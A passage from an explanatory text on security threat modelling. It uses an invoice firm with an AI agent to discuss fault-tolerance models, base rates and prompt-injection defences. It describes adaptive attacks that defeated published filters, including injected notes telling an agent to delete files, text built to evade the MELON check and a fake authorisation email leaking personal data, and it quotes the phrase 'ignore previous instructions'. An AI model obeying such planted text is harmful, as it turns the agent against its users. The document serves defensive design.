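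Charting every combination soon becomes laborious. For the invoice firm, with four decision-makers and six possible assumptions about each, the full chart would have 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 entries. *What Are the Threats?* (Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues, 2019) describes a systematic way to build such a chart and select the relevant cases.

### Combining kinds of misbehaviour

Another way to organise the choice is to divide misbehaviour into separate abilities. *Modelling Human Threats in Socio-Technical Systems*, by Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann, defines four. A "chatty" person gives away information, and a "cocky" person gives away objects such as vouchers. A receipt forger prints false receipts from information he has obtained, and an object forger does the same with physical objects. Everyone also behaves honestly some of the time.

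Since each of the four abilities can be present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. They form a lattice, a partially ordered set in which one combination ranks above another if it has all of the other's abilities and at least one more. The top combination has all four abilities and the bottom has none. Neither "chatty" nor "cocky" ranks above the other, because each has an ability the other lacks.

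Bella and colleagues applied this to two Danish supermarket systems for returning bottles. A machine takes the bottle and prints a voucher, which a cashier exchanges for money. Possible goals are that the cashier pays only for a voucher that a machine printed, only for a bottle that someone returned, or only for a bottle that someone bought. Stricter versions of the last two require that the person paid is the one who returned or bought the bottle. Neither system guaranteed that the person paid had returned the bottle, or that anyone had bought it. A redesigned system with unforgeable electronic receipts met all the goals.

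When a goal fails at the top of the lattice, the analyst looks for the largest combinations of abilities under which the goal still holds. This is more informative than knowing only that the goal fails. A ticket system might withstand either passengers who reveal what is on their tickets or passengers who own a printer, but not both. The two passengers need not conspire, because one can post a photograph of her ticket and the other can find it and print it.

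The same division would help with the clerk. She may mention to callers when the manager is away, and she may approve payments without reading them. Training her to stop doing one won't stop her from doing the other.

In *Six Characters in Search of a Security Problem*, Martimiano and Martina instead describe six "masks" that users wear: attentive, naive, careless, fearful, busy and elder. The masks are less precise than a list of permitted actions, but they help to explain why the assumptions about one employee might change during a month, since the clerk may be attentive on the third but busy on the thirtieth.

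### When a component may do anything

Byzantine assumptions come from distributed computing, where several computers have to reach the same decision even though some may be faulty. Suppose one server announces "pay" or "hold" to several others. The honest servers must all reach the same decision, and if the announcing server is honest, they must follow its announcement. The messages carry no signatures, so a server can lie about what another server told it.

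Three servers cannot tolerate one faulty member. Suppose the announcer tells A "pay", and B reports that the announcer told it "hold". Either B is lying or the announcer told them different things, and A cannot tell which. If B is the liar, A must choose "pay", because the announcer is honest. But A sees the same messages if the announcer is the liar, so it chooses "pay" then too. In that case B, which heard "hold" from the announcer, chooses "hold" by the same reasoning, and the two honest servers disagree.

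A fourth server solves the problem. The announcer sends its value to A, B and C, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each adopts the majority of its three reports:

- If C is faulty, the honest announcer says "pay" to everyone. C may tell A and B that it heard "hold", but each of them has two reports of "pay" and one of "hold", so both pay.
- If the announcer is faulty, it might say "pay" to A and B and "hold" to C. After the exchange, all three have the same reports, "pay", "pay" and "hold", so all three pay.

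In general, with unsigned messages, *n* parties can tolerate *f* faulty ones only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Tolerating two faulty parties therefore requires at least seven in total. It also requires more rounds of messages than tolerating one.

Byzantine agreement guarantees that the servers agree, but they can agree on something false. If a fraudster's email deceives the announcer, four servers can all agree on a false account number. The formula also doesn't help if the parties fail together. Four copies of the same AI agent might all accept the same fraudulent email, which would make *f* four instead of one. The invoice firm could use Byzantine agreement to keep copies of its supplier record consistent, but it would still need another way to decide what belongs in the record.

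### When everyone might cheat a little

The formula also assumes that most parties are reliable. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) points out that this is a poor assumption when every party would benefit from cheating. The paper considers services that run on many people's computers, such as a group of students who store backups for one another. Any student might prefer to use the others' disks without offering his own. If all such behaviour counts as a Byzantine fault, every member of the group could be faulty.

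Aiyer and colleagues divide the participants into three classes. *Altruistic* participants follow the protocol even when it leaves them worse off. *Rational* participants depart from it if and only if doing so increases their net benefit. *Byzantine* participants may do anything, because they are broken, under someone else's control or pursuing a benefit that the designer does not know about. The protocol must protect everyone who is not Byzantine, without relying on any participant to be altruistic. At most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* participants may be Byzantine, so tolerating one requires at least five participants.

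To predict what rational participants will do, a designer has to know their costs and benefits. Aiyer and colleagues count computing time, storage and the threat of fines among the costs. They also assume that rational participants do not collude, and they classify any who do as Byzantine.

The model leads to different remedies from those for honest mistakes. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later signs and returns the wrong data, the two messages prove its misconduct. Silence is harder to punish, because nobody else can tell whether the accuser or the accused is at fault. Participants can respond by refusing service to anyone who fails to send them an expected message. Designers can also ensure that, where a participant can choose between two messages, the wrong one takes no less effort to send. The invoice firm fails to do this if approving a payment takes one click and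 holding it requires a written explanation.

A clerk who skips checks to leave early fits the rational class, because the firm can estimate what she gains. A clerk who secretly owns a supplier does not fit it well, because the firm does not know what she stands to gain. Under the definitions of Aiyer and colleagues, she is Byzantine as long as the firm does not know this. A clerk who shares the proceeds with a supplier is colluding, which makes her Byzantine under the same definitions, whatever the firm knows about her share.

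### Where an AI agent belongs on the scale

An AI agent that may act on any text it reads closely resembles the untrained person described by Basin and colleagues. Outsiders can add to what either knows, ask for what it knows and tell it what to do next. The main consequence also carries over, so if the agent can both read a secret and send messages to outsiders, the analyst should assume that an outsider can obtain the secret.

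The model was built for people, and applying it to agents is an imperfect analogy. An agent often has abilities that the untrained person lacks, such as running programs and acting hundreds of times an hour. It also ignores many malicious instructions, so the assumption describes the worst it might do, and only measurement can show how often it would do it. Because Basin and colleagues disregard the reasons for a deviation, the assumption covers an agent that pursues an aim of its own as well as one that a fraudster has deceived, as long as it acts through the same tools.

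Rules in the agent's system prompt are not enough reason to move the agent up the scale and treat it as a component that keeps a few fixed rules, even when they closely resemble the four guidelines. For example, an administrator might write "never send bank details to anyone except the payment interface" or "always compare a new account number with the supplier record".

A system prompt does not justify leaving a language model's failures out of the analysis. In the formal model, a person who knows a rule never breaks it, and the proof of security depends on this. A language model has only a learned tendency to follow its system prompt, and a single email that gets it to break a rule is enough to invalidate a proof that excluded such emails. The prompt may still be well worth writing because it can make failures rarer.

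It is safe to assume that an agent will follow a rule if the program around the model enforces it. An agent with no tool for sending email cannot break the rule "never send bank details by email", whatever it reads. If the payment interface rejects any account number missing from the supplier record, the agent cannot pay an unlisted account, although it might still try to have the record changed. It is therefore appropriate to assume that most agents will do anything they are told, within the limits of tools they cannot alter.

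People break rules too. A clerk who has promised to telephone every supplier may stop in a busy week. Basin and colleagues accept that most people fit neither of their approaches neatly and that a realistic model would combine them. They leave this for later work because the number of possible behaviours would grow dramatically. If a threat model assumes that a person or agent always follows a rule, that assumption needs evidence. For the clerk, the evidence might be a log of her calls.

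### The cost of a wrong choice

A threat model misses attacks if it assumes that people and agents deviate less than they really do. If a bank analysed its OK button only for customers who use it perfectly, its proof of security would be correct, but the product would still fail in ordinary use.

An assumption that is too harsh wastes money and can make every design look equally bad. Under the harshest assumption about the customer, five of the six telephone protocols fail to protect her transactions. An analyst who tests only that assumption never learns that three of them, and MP-Auth with its verification code, would be secure if the customer followed one simple rule. Excessive caution can also produce a false success. Basin and colleagues noticed that a customer who is forbidden to send "OK" satisfies the security property, because the bank never accepts a transaction. They therefore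 also required every protocol to be able to complete its task. The invoice firm needs the same requirement, because it could otherwise avoid paying fraudsters by paying nobody.

A sensible procedure is to test the two extremes of the person's behaviour first. If a goal fails even when she never errs, the design is at fault and training will not help. If it holds even when she does anything she is told, the firm need not worry about her behaviour for that goal. Otherwise, the analyst looks for the least demanding rule that makes the goal hold, and the firm decides whether it can rely on people to follow that rule.

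The choice can differ from task to task, even for one person. Checking 1,000 payments a month by telephone would be expensive, but checking only the cases where a supplier changes banks would not be, if there are about ten a month (another illustrative figure).

### Choices for the invoice firm

| Party | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can write to the mailbox | Byzantine | The firm has no control over outsiders, and several may work together |
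| AI agent | Does anything it is told, within its tools | It reads outsiders' text, and its prompt cannot guarantee obedience |
| Clerk, routine payments | Makes one slip per payment | She knows the task but repeats it about 50 times a day |
| Clerk, changes of bank details | Keeps a few fixed rules | The cases are rare enough for the firm to train her and inspect her records |
| Manager | Deviates when it pays | He gains from a short queue and sets the clerk's deadlines |
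| Administrator | Keeps one rule: change the agent's instructions only after speaking to the manager | He acts rarely, has great power over the agent and is worth impersonating |
| Payment interface and database | Never err | Ordinary technical faults need a separate analysis |

The most important goal is that a supplier's bank details change only when the supplier has asked for it. The first test assumes that the clerk never errs. The goal still fails, because a fraudster's email can deceive the agent and the clerk follows instructions to approve what the agent's summary reports. Training the clerk therefore cannot fix the present design.

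Suppose the firm now tells her to phone the supplier and enter the account number she hears, instead of approving the agent's version. She must take the phone number only from the existing supplier record and enter only an account number she heard on that call. If she follows both rules, the fraudster's email can prompt a call but cannot supply the new account number.

Under the assumption about the agent, the fraudster has another route. If the agent can also prepare changes to telephone numbers, the fraudster can send two emails. The first asks the firm to update the supplier's telephone number, which the clerk approves as routine. The second asks it to update the bank account. The clerk then follows both of her rules, but her call goes to the fraudster. The firm therefore has to protect contact details as carefully as bank details.

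Finally, the analyst should repeat the test with harsher assumptions about the people. A manager who wants the queue cleared by Friday may tell the clerk to skip the calls, so the clerk needs the authority to refuse. If the clerk is Byzantine, the telephone check offers no protection, because she makes the call, reports the answer and enters the number.

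## Why ordinary-looking input is treated as possibly hostile

The invoice firm's threat model assumes that anyone who can write to the mailbox may do anything, although nearly all the emails are honest. Every email is therefore an untrusted input, meaning one that someone outside the trusted parties could have written or altered, however normal it looks. The firm handles a long-standing supplier's monthly invoice in the same way as a message from a stranger because of how attackers choose their messages and how little a reader can learn from a message's appearance.

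### Appearance as evidence

Looking normal is evidence that an email is honest only if honest emails look normal more often than hostile ones do. Careless fraudsters misspell the supplier's name, so correct spelling makes careless fraud less likely, but a careful fraudster also copies the logo, layout and numbering from a genuine invoice. If all fraudsters were that careful, a normal look would not be evidence of honesty. Some forgeries may even look more normal than genuine emails, because a supplier's staff sometimes write in a hurry from a private account.

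Features that are hard to fake remain more useful for recognising genuine input. For example, few fraudsters can answer a call to the phone number the firm recorded for a supplier two years ago, whereas anyone can copy the supplier's logo in a minute.

Accidents differ from attacks because nobody designs them to escape notice. If the agent copies a total from the wrong line, the result may well look odd, and a check for odd totals has a fair chance of catching it. The check is much weaker against someone who knows which totals look odd and can choose one that doesn't.

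### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the firm's email provider filters 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are hostile, and that the filter catches 99% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It catches 99 hostile inputs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or 0.98%.

People tend to expect a much higher share because they overlook how rare the hostile inputs are. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical test that has the same proportions: the test is 99% accurate, 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, and a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The general formula is

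share of alarms that are real = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

where *h* is the share of inputs that are hostile, *c* is the filter's catch rate and *f* is the rate at which it flags honest inputs. When *h* is tiny, *f* largely determines the result. Catching all 100 hostile inputs would raise the real share only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag about 1 honest input in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than it does now.

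Axelsson applied the formula to a hypothetical computer installation with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. He found no evidence of how many false alarms operators will tolerate in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

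### When the attacker adapts

The filter's developers must have measured its 99% catch rate on attacks they already knew. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works, discarding the messages the filter catches and sending more of the kind it passes. The catch rate then falls even though the filter is unchanged, while the false alarms continue as before because honest senders have no reason to change what they send.

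| Catch rate | Hostile inputs caught | Hostile inputs passed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hostile share of passed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 0.98% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 9,999 | 0.50% | 1 in 19,800 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.10% | 1 in 11,000 |

The last column matters most to the clerk, who sees only what the filter lets through. Before filtering, 1 input in 10,000 was hostile. If the filter catches 10% of hostile inputs, the figure is still 1 in 11,000, so she learns almost nothing from knowing that an email has passed.

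*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how far catch rates fall when attackers adapt to a defence, using twelve published defences for language models. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model. Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored the defended system's responses and used the best attempts to write new ones. In some experiments a language model wrote the new attempts. In another, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most defences reported success rates near zero. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones.

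Four of the defences were filters. When they protected an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated search got past three of them in at least 90% of cases and past the fourth in 71%. Many of the successful texts looked harmless. One was a short note claiming that company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a tracking file. A filter that does not know the company's policies cannot reject such a note without also rejecting many genuine notes.

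Another defence, MELON, ran the agent a second time with only a request to summarise the text it had read. If the agent tried the same actions again, the text had presumably caused them. The attackers wrote texts that asked for the harmful action but told any system producing a summary to ignore the request. With full knowledge of the defence, they succeeded 95% of the time.

These attackers had advantages that a fraudster writing to the invoice firm might lack. The automated search could make up to 800 attempts per case, and it received the filter's confidence score after each one. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken, however much effort it took. A fraudster usually sees only whether the money arrives, although he may be able to practise on his own copy of a commercial filter. Models also differ in how well they resist attack. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every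 attack in a fixed set, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of cases with no added defence and in 47% when the system marked which text to trust. Newer models may do better still. Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks, so a filter is worth keeping, but the text it passes may still be hostile.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C similarly warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. He adds that attackers may give themselves away while refining an attack, since they are likely to cause failed actions that the system's owner can log and investigate.

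OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recognising a malicious input to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email that follows up on a restructuring meeting, lists some routine tasks, and then states that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. Outside researchers reported the attack in 2025, and it worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails thoroughly. To recognise the lie, a filter would need information about whether the meeting took place and whether the compliance system exists.

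### Employees as filters

Many organisations expect their staff to catch what the software misses. UC San Diego Health has about 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month, and its gateway blocks half of them. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month could still get through, even with a success rate of 99.9%.

The same organisation ran a trial of phishing training, which teaches employees to recognise fraudulent emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for more than 19,500 employees, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw either one of four kinds of training or, in a randomly chosen control group, an error page. The trained groups clicked less often than the control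 group, but on average by only 1.7 percentage points. How recently employees had completed their separate annual security course made no significant difference.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy and 27.7% on one about the dress code. An attacker who switches from the weakest of these messages to the strongest therefore raises the click rate by 29 percentage points, about seventeen times as much as training lowered it. Many employees who avoided one email also clicked on a later one. About 10% clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end.

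The trial measured training as employers usually deliver it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may already have been more careful. The clerk would also have to do more than click on a link before a supplier's bank details changed, so the trial does not measure her error rate. Still, it suggests that awareness training is a weak defence against an attacker who can choose the subject of the email.

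### Harm spread over harmless messages

Software or a person checking inputs one at a time can catch an attack only if at least one input is harmful in itself. The attack on XZ Utils, a widely used set of file-compression programs, began with more than a year of useful contributions to the project.

According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the first small patch in October 2021. The patches that followed seem fine even in hindsight. In 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and urged Lasse Collin, who maintained xz unpaid, to hand it over to someone else. The attacker probably created these accounts to put pressure on him. By the end of that year, Tan could add code directly, which meant that nobody else had to approve it (The Intercept, 2024).

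In June 2023, another account submitted a change that could have been an innocent speed improvement but later gave the malicious code a way in. Tan added that code in February 2024, hidden in test files. The project had always contained files of this kind, and nobody was likely to read them closely. On affected systems, the code let the attacker run any command without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered it in March 2024, after it had reached test versions of the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora.

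Tan's early patches had nothing wrong with them, so even a perfect inspector would have been right to approve them. They earned Tan a permission that meant later changes did not have to be inspected. Honest volunteers earn trust in the same way, so Collin could not have told Tan from a genuine volunteer by the quality of the work. Having to do good work first does deter impatient attackers, since Tan had to keep it up for over two years, but good work is better evidence of competence than of good faith.

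Software that learns what is normal has the same weakness. Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually train it to treat his illegitimate activities as normal. A fraudster uses a much shorter version of this method when he first changes a supplier's telephone number, in an email that looks like a routine update, and later changes its bank account.

### Borrowed authority

A request can also do harm that the person making it could not do directly, because whoever carries it out has more access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in the company's own directory, so the company gave it permission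 to write to that directory.

The company kept its billing records in that directory too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to alter the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the customer and the company and could not keep the two apart. He considers having the compiler check the file name, but rejects each version of that check. The directory did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might legitimately want output there. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever the company created another sensitive file. The compiler needed to know whose authority it was using to write to the file, and the name did not show that.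 Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

The invoice agent is a deputy of this kind. The firm lets it draft changes to the supplier record based on suppliers' emails, so anyone who can send an email can try to misuse that permission. The clerk is in a similar position when she approves a change based on the agent's summary. David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it processes the developer's instructions and an outsider's text in the same way. He therefore advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

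### Trust by provenance

If an input's appearance is weak evidence of whether it is hostile, its provenance is a better basis for deciding what it should be allowed to cause. Provenance means where the input came from and who could have altered it on the way. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally links this idea to Hardy's confused deputy problem. It defines what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks and relates that definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted data.

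David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice agent from drafting payments, because no supplier can draft payments in the firm's system. The firm could adopt a more workable reading, in which a supplier's email may lead to a proposal, but the proposal takes effect only on the authority of someone other than the supplier and on information that did not come from the email.

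For the rule to work, provenance must come from the system that received the input, because an attacker can write anything in the text itself, including "already verified by your accounts team". Text made from several sources must also be given only as much trust as the least trusted of them. If the agent summarises an outsider's email together with the firm's own records, the summary is an untrusted input too, even though a colleague's software wrote it.

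Input from a trusted source can also be hostile. A thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can send emails from the supplier's own address, and one of the real maintainers of XZ Utils published its malicious release. A firm can justifiably let input from a trusted source do more, but it still needs to limit what any single source can do.

### The price of suspicion

Treating ordinary input as possibly hostile can make an agent less useful and take up staff time. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter and only 39% with either of the two most disruptive filters. If each of the 10,098 alarms in the illustrative calculation took two minutes to examine, staff would spend about 337 hours to find 99 hostile inputs, and they would probably stop looking long before then. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT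 Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, points out that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which phishing exercises and frequent warnings left employees stressed or tired of security. Suspicion also falls on harmless senders, who make up 9,999 of every 10,000 in the example.

These are strong objections to refusing or flagging whatever seems suspicious. They have much less force against limiting what an input can cause, which doesn't require judging the sender. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so the payment system caps how much any customer can receive, at a level that doesn't affect honest customers with ordinary claims.

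Checking only the most consequential actions also keeps the number of checks small. The invoice firm handles about ten changes of bank details a month, or 120 a year. If one of them is fraudulent (again an illustrative figure) and the clerk must confirm every change by telephone, the clerk makes 119 unnecessary calls to stop one fraud. That ratio is slightly worse than the filter's 101 false alarms for each real one, but one clerk can make all the calls, and the rule does not depend on anyone noticing that the fraudulent request looks odd.

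Limits also have drawbacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not succeed against those defences. But they point out that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. David C accepts that in some cases no design will be good enough. He suggests that a task may be a poor use for a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

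### Whether prompt injection is social engineering

OpenAI treats prompt injection as a form of social engineering and draws on the way employers protect staff from manipulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that this comparison is misleading because social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Employers can train people, but only the developer can repair the model. The article also argues that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

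David C's account of language models confirms that The Decoder is right about the mechanism. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts took a similar view when asked about OpenAI's admission that prompt injection is unlikely ever to go away completely. But the comparison with a clerk leaves out a practical advantage that an attacker has only against the agent, which is that he can try hundreds of messages on a copy without alerting anyone and expect the one that works to work on many other copies.

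The argument that people can be trained to resist deception is weaker. Phishing training barely changed how often employees clicked phishing links in the trial at UC San Diego Health, so training is not a reliable defence that people have and agents lack. A technical fix that stopped a model from ever mistaking an email's contents for an instruction would not be enough either, because the model could still believe a lie about a supplier's bank, just as the clerk could.

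The dispute matters more for deciding who should be responsible for a remedy than for designing one. OpenAI's 2026 article puts most of the burden on the system's designers, recommending that they give an agent the controls a human employee would have in the same position. OpenAI does have an interest in a comparison that makes its product's failures look familiar, and it also advises users to check an agent's actions carefully before confirming them. David C, who rejects the more traditional comparison with attacks on databases, also wants designers to restrict what the agent can do, using ordinary software whose behaviour does not depend on the model's judgement.

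### An email announcing new bank details

Suppose the invoice firm receives an email in a supplier's name. It has the right logo, includes a real invoice number and continues an earlier conversation. The sender writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks for the next payment to go to the new account.

Anyone who has seen one of the supplier's invoices could have produced the logo and the number. The earlier conversation narrows the field to people with access to the supplier's mailbox or the firm's, but one of those could be a thief. The email therefore has enough authority to start an enquiry and not enough to change the record. The firm might handle it as follows:

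1. The program that collects the mail labels the message as coming from outside the firm. The agent prepares a request that keeps this label and has the original email attached. Its summary states that an email *claims* the supplier has changed banks.
2. The clerk telephones the supplier on the number already in the record, which the firm protects as carefully as the bank details.
3. She asks for the new account number without reading out the one in the email, and enters what she hears.
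4. Until she has done so, the firm keeps paying the old account.

The last step prevents outsiders from delaying a supplier's money just by sending an email, though it may look careless. An honest supplier who has already closed the old account may have to wait for the bank to return a payment. At ten minutes a call, the ten changes a month take the clerk less than two hours. She makes the same call whether the email is clumsy or flawless, even when she recognises the name of the person who signed it.

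## Listing what can go wrong at each decision

Every step of the clerk's telephone check can fail. She might call the wrong supplier, mishear a digit or skip the call, or someone might already have altered the number she dials. An analyst who writes down whatever comes to mind will find some of these deviations and overlook others, so several methods supply a fixed set of prompts instead. The clerk's approval of changed bank details shows how they differ. Under the revised procedure, she has five steps:

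1. Open the agent's request and the original email attached to it.
2. Look up the supplier's telephone number in the record.
3. Call the supplier and ask for the new account number.
4. Enter the number she hears.
5. Approve the change.

### STRIDE and the attacker's options

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced it at Microsoft in 1999. An analyst goes through a diagram of the system and asks how an attacker could carry out each kind of threat against each part. Ditz and colleagues did this for their generic human overseer and illustrated the results with the eye clinic.

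- *Spoofing* is posing as someone else. The study concentrates on stolen credentials and lists the overseer, her superior and the advisory board as targets. In the clinic, an email that seems to come from IT support tricks a doctor into revealing her remote login. The invoice clerk might get a call from someone posing as her manager.
- *Tampering* is malicious alteration. It can affect every data flow and the overseer's support software. A patient could wear contact lenses that look normal to staff but make the AI system misread the scan. In the invoice firm, the most dangerous target is the supplier's recorded telephone number.
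- *Repudiation* usually means denying an action that nobody can prove took place. The clerk might claim to have called a supplier when the firm keeps no log of calls. Ditz and colleagues use the word more broadly, for prohibited operations in general, and deal with bribery and coercion here.
- *Information disclosure* is reading data without permission. A patient left alone in a consulting room could copy records from the doctor's computer. The clerk might read a supplier's current account number to a stranger on the telephone.
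- *Denial of service* makes a system unavailable. If an attack disables the clinic's network, the scanner can still work on its own, so examinations may continue without effective oversight. The clerk might lose access to the record that holds the telephone numbers.
- *Elevation of privilege* is gaining rights that the system did not grant. The clinic's AI system may only write to one location in the shared storage, but an attacker who plugs a device into the scanner might use it to reach other data. In the invoice firm, an attacker might get the agent's drafts into the supplier record without the clerk's approval.

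Bribery and coercion fit poorly under repudiation. The usual remedy for repudiation is a reliable log, but a log would show a bribed clerk's approval as normal. Bribery and coercion also damage different assets, since a threat takes away the overseer's self-control and a bribe takes away her fitting intentions. Ditz and colleagues recommend training for both. For coercion, they add a procedure for reporting threats and secure channels for whistleblowers. For bribery, they add rules requiring staff to disclose conflicts of interest.

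The study's denial-of-service category covers computers and networks but not an exhausted overseer. An earlier version, arranged by type of attack, describes an attacker who plants a hidden trigger in the AI system's training data that later fills the overseer's screen with trivial notifications and confirmation requests until she is too tired to work reliably. The invoice clerk would be much easier to overload. Fifty plausible emails about new bank details would take more than eight hours to check by phone, at ten minutes a call. An analyst can find this threat with STRIDE by treating the clerk's attention as a service with limited capacity.

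### Four ways an approval can be unsafe

STPA, the method behind the control structures described earlier, starts from losses, so the analyst does not need to imagine an attacker first. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the procedure for systems that contain AI agents. From the losses, the analyst identifies hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. In the invoice firm, one hazard is that the supplier record contains an account number the supplier did not provide. The firm loses no money until the next payment, so it still has time to correct the record.

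Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, here that the record must contain only account numbers that suppliers provided. Carlucci and colleagues add further constraints in "if-then" form for when the first one fails. For example, if the record contains a false number, the firm must find it before it sends the next payment.

For every control action, the analyst then asks whether it could cause a hazard in four situations. The clerk's approval could do so in these ways:

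- *Not given.* The supplier really has changed banks, but the request stays in the queue and the firm pays a closed account.
- *Given when harmful.* The clerk approves a change that the supplier never requested, or approves a genuine change with a wrong digit.
- *Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order.* She approves before making the call, or after the month's payment has left.
- *Stopped too soon or continued too long.* An approval is a single click and has no duration, but a hold does. She might lift a hold before the supplier has confirmed anything, or leave it in place for weeks afterwards.

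Mylius leaves causes and existing safeguards out of this stage. A team that considered safeguards here might trust its telephone check and never write down that the clerk could approve a false change.

The next step is to look for causes, which the *STPA Handbook* divides into reasons a controller might give an unsafe command and reasons a correct command might not have its intended effect. The clerk might approve a false change because she believes a colleague has made the call, because the manager told her to skip it, or because the recorded telephone number now belongs to a fraudster. Even if she enters the right number, the software might save it under another supplier with a similar name. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an unsafe control action can occur even when every component in the loop is working properly, as in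 the case of the fraudster's number.

STPA-Sec, a security variant developed by William Young and Nancy Leveson, keeps this procedure but also asks the analyst to list how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe approval. A fraudster could replace the recorded telephone number first, phone the clerk at the end of the month pretending to be the manager, or bribe the clerk. The losses and unsafe actions stay the same when fraudsters change their methods, so the firm can update the causes without starting again. How well the analyst can list these causes depends heavily on what they know about attackers, and STRIDE's six categories can help. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method, so the firm still has to estimate likelihoods before it can rank the results.

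### Errors at each step of the task

SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, 1986) works at a finer scale. The analyst divides a task into steps and classifies each as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection between options. Each class has a short list of typical errors, which for checks includes omitting the check or carrying it out on the wrong object. For every plausible error, the analyst notes the consequence, whether a later step could correct it, and a possible remedy.

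Looking up the telephone number is a retrieval, so the clerk might get the number of a different supplier. Entering the account number is an action, and she might swap two digits. None of the five steps would catch that mistake, and an analyst who treats "approve the change" as one action could easily miss this gap. As a simple remedy, before hanging up, the clerk can read back the number she has entered.

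An analyst can list errors by their visible form, such as an omitted or repeated action, or by their mental cause, such as a lapse of attention, and the choice affects which failures the analyst finds. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser's *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* discusses computer methods that generate errors from each kind of list and then search a model of the machine for dangerous results. Researchers had used both kinds of method on a radiation therapy machine and a pain medication pump, and neither reproduced the failures that the other found. Methods based on form were better at finding the effects of small extra actions, such as an unintended key press, while methods based on cause tended to find lapses at a higher level of the task. A combined list, organised by where the person departs from the task, accounted for the failures found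 by both methods. The designers of the combined method ran this test themselves, on only two machines, but the result is still a good reason to check an error list of one kind against one of the other.

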